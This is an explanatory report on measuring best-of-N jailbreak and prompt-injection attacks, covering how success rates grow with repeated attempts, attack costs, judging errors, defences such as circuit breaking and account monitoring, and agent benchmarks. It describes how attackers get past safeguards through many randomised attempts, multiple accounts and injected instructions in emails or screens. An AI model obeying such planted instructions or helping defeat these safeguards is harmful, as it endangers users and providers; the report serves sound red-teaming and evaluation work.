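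The published costs for the first 100 attempts are probably too low. Published costs rise almost exactly in proportion to N, even though fewer requests need further attempts as the run goes on. They are highest for the two Gemini models, where the attack failed on the most requests. Hughes and colleagues therefore seem to have divided the cost of each full run evenly among its 10,000 attempts. If so, the first 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost roughly three times the published $9, which is still cheap.

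The dollar amounts depend on 2024 token prices and the choice of judge. For the cheapest models, grading by GPT-4o made up about 95% of the cost. An attacker who wants a single answer could use a cheaper judge or skim the longer replies.

An attacker who wants only one request answered pays for attempts at that request, not for a whole test set. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, so the expected cost is the price of an attempt divided by p. At an assumed price of $0.003 per attempt, the expected cost is $0.30 when p is 1%, $30 when p is 0.01%, and $3,000 when p is one in a million.

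Combining random variation with another attack can further reduce the number of attempts needed, by a factor of 28 or more in some of Hughes and colleagues' tests.

### Putting a price on resistance

A success rate counts a request the same whether the attack succeeds on the first attempt or the last, so several researchers have proposed measures that include the attacker's effort.

The simplest measure is the average cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) calculates it by dividing the effort spent per request by the success rate, and rates a defence by the factor by which it multiplies that cost. The formula does not depend on the number of requests in the test, but it does depend on the limit on attempts. On GPT-4o, the average cost per success is $0.11 with a limit of 100 attempts and $6.14 with a limit of 10,000, so two defences are comparable only under the same limit. The average also understates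 the cost of the last successes in the longer run, which is $34 each.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) keeps the success rate but gives less credit for successes that take more steps. With the setting used in its experiments, every success scores between 0.8 and 1, even one that uses the attacker's whole budget. That penalty is far too small for an attack whose cost per success can vary a thousandfold.

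*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a set share of the requests in a subject area. The estimate is roughly the price per attempt multiplied by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts spent on each. Best-of-N attacks do not produce universal jailbreaks, because most successful variants are unreliable even on their own request. A model could therefore be cheap to break once even if a reusable jailbreak is expensive to find.

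Dollar costs change with prices and hardware. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack has used, on average, by the time it has succeeded on half the requests. The paper compares three attacks with up to ten queries per request: ready-made templates, rewording by another language model, and a search that uses the target's weights. On Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, all three attacks succeeded on every request before any safety training. The template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, the rewording attack 11.2 trillion and the search 59.3 trillion. On the fully trained version, these figures rose to 26, 72 and 504 trillion.

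Within a single model, the computation needed for an attack also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Counting operations can make a larger model look harder to attack even if it complies just as often, because it needs more operations for every reply. The count also doesn't measure what customers of a commercial model pay, which is a price per token regardless of what the computation costs the provider.

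### One reply or many

Researchers testing adaptive attacks often use nearly all their computation to improve an input, then judge a single reply at temperature 0. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that this makes models look safer than they are. They ran five existing attacks on four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests, and sampled many replies to the inputs each attack produced.

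One step of improving the input took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more reply. Moving computation from improving inputs to sampling replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or reached the same rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

A single reply can also give a different impression of which model is safer. Under one of the attacks, the success rates were:

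| Model | One reply | 50 replies | One reply, corrected for false positives | 50 replies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 25% | 62% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama with one reply but less safe with 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severely harmful replies. The ranking still reverses after they correct for judging errors, but differences of five to eight points on 100 requests could be chance, and under another of the attacks Llama did worse with both one reply and 50. The large rise between one reply and 50 is much better established than the change in ranking.

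The gain from each tenfold increase in attempts also peaked in the middle of the range when no attack was used. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 16% of the plain requests. When Beyer and colleagues resampled them at temperature 1, the success rate was 12% with one reply, 31% with 10, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. The successive gains were therefore 19, 25 and 15 percentage points.

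Beyer and colleagues compared the inputs that five adaptive attack methods produced at later steps with those from the first step, and found that only two of the methods consistently produced better inputs. When an adaptive attack's success rate rises from step to step, much of the rise may therefore come from the extra replies rather than from better inputs. Testers can check this by sampling the same number of replies to the first input.

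Repeating an input can also take less computation than trying a new variant. On Llama 3.1 8B, reading an input took at least 2.4 trillion operations and writing a reply took 3.8 trillion. Software that stores the processed input needs to read it only once, so a repeat can take about 40% fewer operations. New variants are at least as likely to succeed per attempt, but Biroli finds that an attack with some repeats can still use computation more efficiently.

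### A ceiling or slow growth

A curve that flattens may be approaching a ceiling below 100%, in which case some requests never succeed, however many attempts the attacker makes. If it is instead rising slowly towards 100%, every request succeeds eventually, though the last ones may take more attempts than anyone would pay for.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, describe success with a curve that levels off. They ran four kinds of attack, including one based on sampling, on models of several families and sizes, and measured effort in arithmetic operations. To the results they fitted a saturating exponential, which usually has the form

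success = L × (1 − e^(−C/k)),

where C is the computation spent, L is the ceiling and k sets how quickly the curve approaches it. After an expenditure of k, the curve has covered 63% of the distance to the ceiling, and after 3k, 95%. Wang and colleagues use the fitted curves to compare efficiency. Attacks that reword the request generally needed less computation than those that optimise the input by calculation, and misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

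For a best-of-N attack, the same formula with N in place of C would describe a test set in which a share L of the requests all have the same small p, close to 1/k, and the rest have a p of zero. Real requests differ much more gradually. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much this matters. The table compares three curves that all pass through 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000:

| Attempts (N) | Measured | Power law, no ceiling | Power law, 90% ceiling | Saturating exponential, 78% ceiling |
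|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 62% | 64% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 | not tested | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | not tested | 93% | 88% | 78% |

The saturating exponential misses the middle point by 15 percentage points because it cannot rise steadily over such a wide range of N. This does not undermine Wang and colleagues' fits, which cover other attacks and measure success with a score. A curve that fits an attack well over a short range of effort can still fit poorly over thousands of random attempts, and its fitted L should not be read as the share of requests that can ever be broken.

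Success could still have a ceiling even if that curve is rejected. The power law with a 90% ceiling, which assumes that a tenth of the requests can never be broken, misses the middle measurement by less than two percentage points, well within the uncertainty of a test with 159 requests. Even at 100,000 attempts, the two power laws differ by only three percentage points, or about five requests. Hughes and colleagues write that the trend suggests the attack may eventually break any request, but that much larger runs are needed to confirm this.

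For an attacker, the difference would show mainly in the late gains. Going from 100,000 to a million attempts adds almost six points if the success rate has no ceiling, and three if the ceiling is 90%. Either way, those 900,000 attempts add less than the first hundred did and cost thousands of times as much.

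## How judging errors and unequal budgets distort success rates

The evidence on whether a success rate has a ceiling comes from the last few requests on which the attack succeeds, each after thousands of refusals. By then, the judge has had thousands of chances to misclassify a refusal as a harmful reply, and a single error is enough to make the request count as a success.

### Why repetition multiplies false positives

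A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge accepts as harmful. If the judge wrongly accepts each harmless reply with independent probability f, the chance of at least one false positive in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N, the same formula as for genuine successes with f in place of p. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the measured ASR is 0.1% with one attempt per request, 63% with 1,000 attempts, and nearly 100% with 10,000.

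The judge's misses distort the success rate much less at large N. Suppose a judge catches only half the harmful replies to a request whose p is 1%. The request then appears to have a p of 0.5% and takes about twice as many attempts to break, but the judge will still almost certainly catch a harmful reply within 1,000 attempts.

False positives matter most on hard requests. The table assumes a judge that flags every harmful reply and one harmless reply in 1,000:

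| True p | Share of flags that are false | True chance of success, N = 1,000 | Measured, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 10% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 63% |

Studies of ordinary problem-solving show the same pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, proves that the expected chance of a false pass rises with the number of attempts needed to first pass an imperfect check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models wrote programs that were checked by automated tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the harder tasks that remained.

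In practice, judging errors are not fully independent, which can limit how much they inflate the ASR. If all the false positives occur on a tenth of the requests, they cannot raise the ASR by more than 10 percentage points, however many attempts the tester makes.

### How accurate a judge has to be

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts at each request and wants the judge to wrongly record a success on no more than 5% of the requests where every reply was harmless. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it can wrongly flag at most about one in 195,000 harmless replies. To establish this with 95% confidence, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on roughly 580,000 harmless replies and find no false positives.

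Researchers usually report a judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its recall (the share of harmful replies it flags). Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a purpose-built safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. With one attempt per request, the same replies could therefore produce success rates that differ about tenfold depending on the judge.

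Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. The judge in the table above has a precision of 99% on requests with a p of 10%, but only 9% on requests with a p of 0.01%. Precision measured on a set with many harmful replies is therefore a poor guide to whether flags that appear after thousands of refusals are correct.

Gao recommends that researchers have people label a sample of replies, and then correct the ASR for the judge's precision. The simplest correction multiplies the ASR by the precision, but this can lower it too much when a best-of-N test stops at the first flag. For example, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply and half of the judge's flags are false, the measured ASR@1,000 is 86%. Multiplying by one half gives 43%, while the true ASR@1,000 is 63%. The correction counts every request with a false first flag as unbroken, although many of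 them would have yielded a harmful reply if the run had continued.

### What people found when they read the flagged replies

Hughes and colleagues used automatic filters to remove common false positives, including replies in which the model tried to decipher the garbled text instead of complying. People then checked the remaining flagged replies, but when a false positive had ended a run, this check could not recover the attempts that were never made. Hughes and colleagues warn that the resulting plateaus in success rate on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 wrongly suggest a limit to the attack, and they propose resuming the interrupted runs.

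Biroli could measure judging errors more directly because the long runs continued after each success. From four million replies by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Biroli drew 500 and labelled them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. The main judge was Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, and the stricter one was HarmBench's classifier. The percentages leave out 37 replies that were too unclear to label:

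| Judges' verdicts | Replies in the run | Harmful, of those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 (88%) |
| Main judge only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 (2%) |
| Main judge only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 (12%) |
| Stricter judge only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 (73%) |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 (3%) |

Weighting each group by its size gives the earlier figures, in which 14% of the main judge's flagged replies were harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. On the 20 hardest requests, the main judge flagged about 1.4% of replies.

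The last row also matters because its group is so large. If 3% of those replies were harmful, the judges missed about 119,000 harmful replies, four times as many as they caught between them. The true share of harmful replies would then be about 3.7%, close to the 4.4% that the main judge flagged, even though most of its flags were wrong. This estimate rests on only three harmful replies, and the true share in that group could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. It still illustrates Nguyen and colleagues' warning that a judge can produce roughly the right success rate even when its labels for individual replies differ from people's.

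The choice of judge affected how quickly requests appeared to break more than how many eventually did. According to Biroli's fitted values, a typical request needed about 15 attempts for a 50% chance of success under the main judge, 480 under the stricter one and 1,330 when both had to agree. After 10,000 attempts, the success rates were 100%, 99% and 90%. The gap after many attempts would probably be wider on a model that resists the attack better, since false positives would make up more of the responses judged successful.

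*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on replies from four open models under several attacks, including best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts. People rated 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the published counts, they found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports that the number of replies fell as the harm rating rose, which supports the counts.

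The researchers then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because one judge had already labeled every reply harmful, so it does not show that judges do this badly on plain refusals. However, best-of-N scores depend on the replies that a judge labels harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that best-of-N benefits from false positives more than other attacks do. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before they corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged replies per request so that one mistake does not decide the result.

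### One set of replies, three success rates

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the judge can matter even without random changes to the input. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and collected 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8. Three automated methods graded the results:

- Keyword matching counted a request as broken if any of its replies lacked a listed refusal phrase. The success rate was 100%.
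- A trained classifier judged one reply per request, which a scoring program had selected. The success rate was 80%.
- Qwen3-30B graded replies on whether they refused and on how specific and convincing they were. The success rate was 50%.

An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Some replies that passed the looser tests were incoherent text that contained words from the request but neither refused nor helped.

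All three methods had given a success rate of 0% with a single reply per request. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed real weaknesses in the model, but keyword matching made them look about twice as extensive. The 50% and 42% figures are also uncertain, because nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against independent labels for this task and the hand check relied on one author's subjective judgment.

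### How rankings reverse

The choice of judge can change how attacks rank as well as their measured success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models and found that translating requests into less common languages ranked first under keyword matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, but last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give the attacker nothing new.

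The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which places a request inside a fictional story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request:

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

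The revision turned a 32-point lead for rewriting into a 50-point lead for DeepInception. However, it cut both the rewriting attack's maximum number of replies from 25 to five and its number of separate searches from five to one. With only one starting point, the attack may have explored worse rewordings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reversal came from the number of replies. The revised comparison still does not equalise total effort, because rewriting also uses the model to revise requests and evaluate the results.

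Feng and colleagues provide a cleaner example because they gave both attacks the same number of attempts on GPT-4.1-mini. Random text changes had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM at N = 1 but a higher one by N = 15. At N = 1,000, the success rates were 92.6% for random text changes and 75.2% for ADV-LLM under one judge, and 88.6% and 72.2% under the other, so the choice of judge did not change which attack did better at large N.

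Which of two attacks is better can depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose attack A has a 60% chance of success per attempt on half the requests and no chance on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance per attempt on every request. After one attempt, A's overall success rate is 30% and B's is 5%. But A's rate can never exceed 50%, and B overtakes it at the fourteenth attempt.

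Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample or a significance test would not fix this, because the two numbers measure different things.

### Success on at least one try, or on every try

Most best-of-N studies count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule, under which an attack counts only if it succeeds on all k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of that is p^k. The table compares it with the chance of at least one success:

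| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 | Success on all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The first measure shows whether a persistent attacker can get a harmful reply at all, and the second shows whether an attack works reliably, which matters if someone wants to share an input or build it into an automated tool. As k grows, the first approaches the share of requests with any chance of success, and the second approaches the share on which the attack never fails. The inputs that best-of-N attacks found in 2024 often failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, so the attack can score very high on the first measure and poorly on the second.

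The all-k rule also makes false positives matter less and misses matter more. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has almost no chance of doing so ten times in a row, but a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies would flag ten in a row only 35% of the time.

This protection against false positives requires a new reply on each try. Having a judge score the same reply ten times removes only the random part of its error. A judge that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of refusal as compliance will do so all ten times. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that a result that passes every check is harmful.

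The judge's temperature can also greatly change an all-k score. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the success rate of Crescendo, an adaptive attack spread over several messages, fell from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. They write in their introduction that higher judge temperatures inflate success rates, but their results under this rule show the reverse.

### What a loose definition of success includes

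Even when a judge makes no mistakes, the success rate depends on what it counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues rated partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, along with malicious code that would not run, because they were assessing whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct. Biroli limited replies to 96 tokens, too few for detailed instructions.

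These definitions suit a developer who wants to know how often refusals fail. Hughes and colleagues argue that even small pieces of harmful information can be misused, and they report that most of their successes were comprehensive. But a success rate under these definitions does not measure how often an attacker would get a working answer. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier research in which many apparent jailbreaks contained invented or useless instructions, and other work where models gave deceptive answers that only sounded harmful.

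A stricter definition of success lowers p. If one in 20 of the replies counted as successes for a request is complete and correct, an attacker needs about 20 times as many attempts for the same chance of a usable answer. If the model does not know the answer, no number of attempts will produce it reliably. The difference between loose and strict success rates could therefore be largest on technical requests, where a model may be willing but unable to help.

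An attacker who needs correct information must also recognise it among the responses, as in ordinary best-of-N sampling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* assigned a penalty for accepting faulty programs and found that the benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could become negative. An attacker who follows wrong instructions might similarly lose money or time, or be injured.

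Correctness matters less for some harms. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a threatening or harassing message can do harm as soon as the model has written it, while instructions for a harmful activity may have to be accurate and usable. A definition of success that ignores correctness may therefore overstate the danger of the instructions in a test set, even if it works well for threats and harassment.

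### What to know before comparing two success rates

Nguyen and colleagues and Monteuuis and colleagues both list details that researchers should publish. For two best-of-N results, a reader needs to know:

- how many attempts each test allowed per request, and whether the percentage counts requests or replies
- whether runs stopped at the first flag, and how the researchers calculated success rates below the maximum N
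- which requests they used, and how many
- what a reply had to contain to count as a success
- which judge they used, with what instructions, threshold and temperature, and how many of its flags people confirmed
- whether the judge that guided or stopped the attack also produced the final score
- which version of the model they tested, with what temperature, system instructions, reply length and safety filters
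- how often unaltered requests succeeded with the same number of attempts
- how much the result changed when they repeated the whole test

Success rates can vary widely between runs of a small study. Monteuuis and colleagues ran one best-of-N test with ten requests five times and found success rates that differed by up to 50 percentage points.

Two models can have the same reported success rate but differ in vulnerability if one was attacked more times. Hughes and colleagues report an 89% success rate on GPT-4o after 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues report 89% on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts, according to one of their judges. Both tests used random text changes and 159 HarmBench requests. At 1,000 attempts, the rate for GPT-4o is 74%, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini is more vulnerable. The size of that gap is uncertain because people checked only the GPT-4o results. Running both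 sets of saved replies through the same judge, and having people check the replies it flags, would give a fairer comparison.

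## Defences, and attacks on AI agents measured over many attempts

A defence also needs testing at more than one N, because it can look strong after one attempt and have almost no effect after a thousand. How well it works as N grows depends on what it changes. Some defences lower the per-attempt success probability p on every request, and some lower it mainly on the requests that are easiest to break. Others leave p unchanged and stop the attack early.

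### How a defence changes the curve

The table applies three hypothetical defences to the earlier worked example, in which p follows a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution across requests and averages 9.1%. The first divides every p by ten. The second caps p at 1%. The third gives the provider a 1% chance of catching and blocking the attacker at each attempt, assuming the attacker uses a new account for each request.

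| Attempts allowed | No defence | Every p cut to a tenth | No p above 1% | 1% chance of a block per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 74% | 89% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 96% | 66% |

The 1% cap would rank first in a test with one attempt per request, since it removes more than 90% of the successes. After 1,000 attempts it makes no visible difference, because a request with a p of 1% has almost certainly been broken by then, and the requests still unbroken were already hard to break without the cap.

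Cutting the chance of success per attempt to a tenth for every request still helps against an attacker who makes many attempts, because breaking 89% of the requests then takes 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

Blocking has no effect on a single attempt, but it is the only defence under which the success rate stops rising as attempts increase. The rate levels off at about 66% because attacks on easy requests usually succeed before the provider catches the attacker. Adding the 1% cap, which does not help at large N on its own, lowers that figure to about 41% because attacks on easy requests then take long enough for the provider to react.

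### Circuit breaking and Cygnet in 2024

Circuit breaking is a form of training that disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful replies. Hughes and colleagues attacked a Llama 3 model with this defence and Cygnet, a commercial service from the security company Gray Swan. Cygnet combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. Their text attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet, compared with 52% for the Llama 3 model with circuit breaking and 94% for the ordinary Llama 3.

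Hughes and colleagues reached 67% only after tuning the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The two tests therefore differ, and Cygnet's extra defences did not necessarily make it weaker.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" calls the attack "similarly effective" against defences like circuit breaking in its abstract. That understates the defence's effect, since circuit breaking raised the share of requests for which all 10,000 attempts failed from 6% to 48%. It also changed which requests were hardest, so it seems to have done more than lower the chance of success per attempt evenly across requests.

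### Catching the attacker

Suppose a request has a p of 0.1% and each attempt carries a 1% chance, c, that the provider detects the attack and blocks the account. The attack ends with a success or a block, whichever comes first. The chance that success comes first is roughly

p ÷ (p + c) = 0.001 ÷ 0.011, or about 9%.

With no one watching, 10,000 attempts at the same request would almost certainly succeed.

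Monitoring also makes safety training more valuable. If training cuts p from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 10,000 unmonitored attempts succeeds falls from nearly 100% to 63%, and an attacker can raise it again by making more attempts. With the monitor in place, the chance of success falls from 9% to 1%, and an attacker whose account is blocked can't keep trying.

But the attacker may have other accounts. With ten of them, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.909^10, or about 61%, and an attacker with no limit on accounts would need 11 on average to succeed. The protection therefore depends on how much an account costs and whether the provider can tell that several belong to one person.

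False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and the provider closes an account after any flag, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless messages has about a 10% chance of losing their account. Monitoring whole accounts should work better than judging each message alone, since thousands of garbled versions of one question form an obvious pattern.

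Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar argument. It describes its tests of AI agents as deliberately generous to the attacker, partly because repeated attempts against a real system would raise the chance of detection. The 1% in the example above is an assumption, and the real chance could be much higher or lower.

### What an attempt means for an agent

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as reading email, running code or controlling a browser. In tests of prompt injection, each scenario pairs a task with a harmful action, such as sending out private data, that the attacker requests in hidden instructions. A scenario is equivalent to a request in a jailbreaking test, so ASR@N is the share of scenarios in which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

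An attacker can also make many attempts by sending the same attack to many agents. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises them. If a thousand agents each had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. In practice, the outcomes may be correlated when the agents run on the same model.

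Blocking accounts helps little here, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the model's provider. The defender has to recognise the planted text or stop the harmful action.

Developers now publish success rates for attacks on AI agents at several numbers of attempts, but none of these tests uses anything like random changes to letters or sounds. Some use attacks that people wrote and testers selected because they worked well, and others use adaptive attackers. These rates show how repeated attempts help skilled attackers, and they should not be plotted on the same curve as the best-of-N results from 2024.

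### Curated attacks

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). The benchmark uses attacks that Gray Swan collected from an arena where thousands of experts tried to break leading models, keeping only those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Rates for competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%.

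The figures for Opus 4.5 rule out one shared p for all scenarios:

| Attempts | Measured | Every p = 4.7% | 63% of scenarios with p = 7.5%, others zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% | 63% |

The last column fits well, but many other distributions would fit three numbers about as well. The fit also does not show that 37% of scenarios are safe, since a p of 0.01% would look the same as zero after 100 attempts. Once an attacker has tried everything on a curated list, further attempts only repeat earlier ones.

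Anthropic has since dropped ART because its models were resisting nearly all of the attacks. The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several AI developers and two government bodies, one British and one American. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks:

| Model | Version | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
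|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | not given | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | not given | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | not given | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

In the July version, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. If all scenarios were equally hard, Sol's rate would have reached 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the measured 20.0%. The Claude models' measured rates are closer to those calculated this way, but this is weak evidence that their scenarios are equally hard, because when the single-attempt success rate is this small, differences in difficulty have little effect on the rate after 15 attempts.

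The choice of attacks also made a large difference between the two versions. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% with the larger set. For Fable 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.8% in July, compared with 6.5% in September. A new model could therefore score lower on a newer version of the test despite being easier to attack than its predecessor, and this would go unnoticed unless the testers reran the predecessor on that version.

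Very low success rates are also uncertain because they are based on few successes. Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs for Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%, which would put the success rate over 15 attempts between roughly 0.3% and 2.4%.

Comparisons between companies need more care. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without defences specific to prompt injection, while other companies' public services may have included some. It also found that models targeted in its competitions tend to do worse, because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic left such models out of the September results. Among the other companies' models that remained, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced in *Introducing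 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Adaptive attackers

Anthropic also tests agents with Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its injections. It makes up to 200 attempts in each scenario. On coding tasks, it succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 and in 10.0% of scenarios after 200 attempts. The figures for the older Sonnet 4.5 were 17.7% and 70.0%. Both models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before acting.

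The July 2026 system card makes the differences between scenarios easier to see, because it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken. The last column below calculates how many scenarios would have broken if all of them had the same p. These results are for models using extended thinking and no additional safeguards:

| Model | Agent's task | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected with one shared p |
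|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Operating a screen | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

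On the screen tasks, the average success rate of 0.54% against Opus 5 represents 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked in 7.5% of the 200 attempts at that scenario and in none of the 200 attempts at each of the other 13.

Part of this bunching may come from the attacker reusing an injection that works, so that a single discovery can produce many successes in the same scenario. This is less of a concern for the coding tasks, where Gray Swan trained the attacker on older models and then ran it unchanged against new ones.

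According to the September system card, professional testers wrote the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on later models. The attacks may suit Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5, which would exaggerate the improvement from one to the other. The gap between two models can also depend on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. On browsing tasks, attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Claude Sonnet 5 (3.70% and 0.93%), but the attacks broke almost as many scenarios on Sonnet 5 (9, compared with 11).

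### Agents that read screens

Some agents work through a graphical interface. They look at screenshots and then click and type as a person would, so an attacker can plant instructions in anything that appears on the screen.

The best-known figures for such agents are for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of the attempts succeeded.

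78.6% is 11 out of 14, rounded, and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. If the test used the same 14 screen scenarios as later ones, the safeguards protected three scenarios, and a different choice of tasks could have changed the result a lot.

Screen tasks are not always easier to attack than coding tasks. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was 0% on screen tasks and 10.0% on coding tasks. On the IPI benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on screen tasks, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. But Shade succeeded against the same model in 31 of 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts. An agent that resists 15 attacks written for other models can still fail often against an attacker that trained on the test scenarios and has 200 attempts.

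Shade also broke more coding scenarios on Opus 5 in the September system card (27) than in the July one (13). A safeguard may be partly responsible for the increase. When a classifier suspects a dangerous cyber or biology request, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8, and the September tests were the first to include these handovers. In July, attacks on coding agents had succeeded about 13 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Shade broke 7 scenarios both times on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not list among the models tested with handovers.

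This explanation is uncertain because handovers did not noticeably raise success rates on the IPI benchmark, and Gray Swan may have strengthened Shade between the two tests. Still, a safeguard against one danger can raise p for another if it hands work to a weaker model, so testers need to attack the whole system as customers use it.

### What safeguards around an agent add

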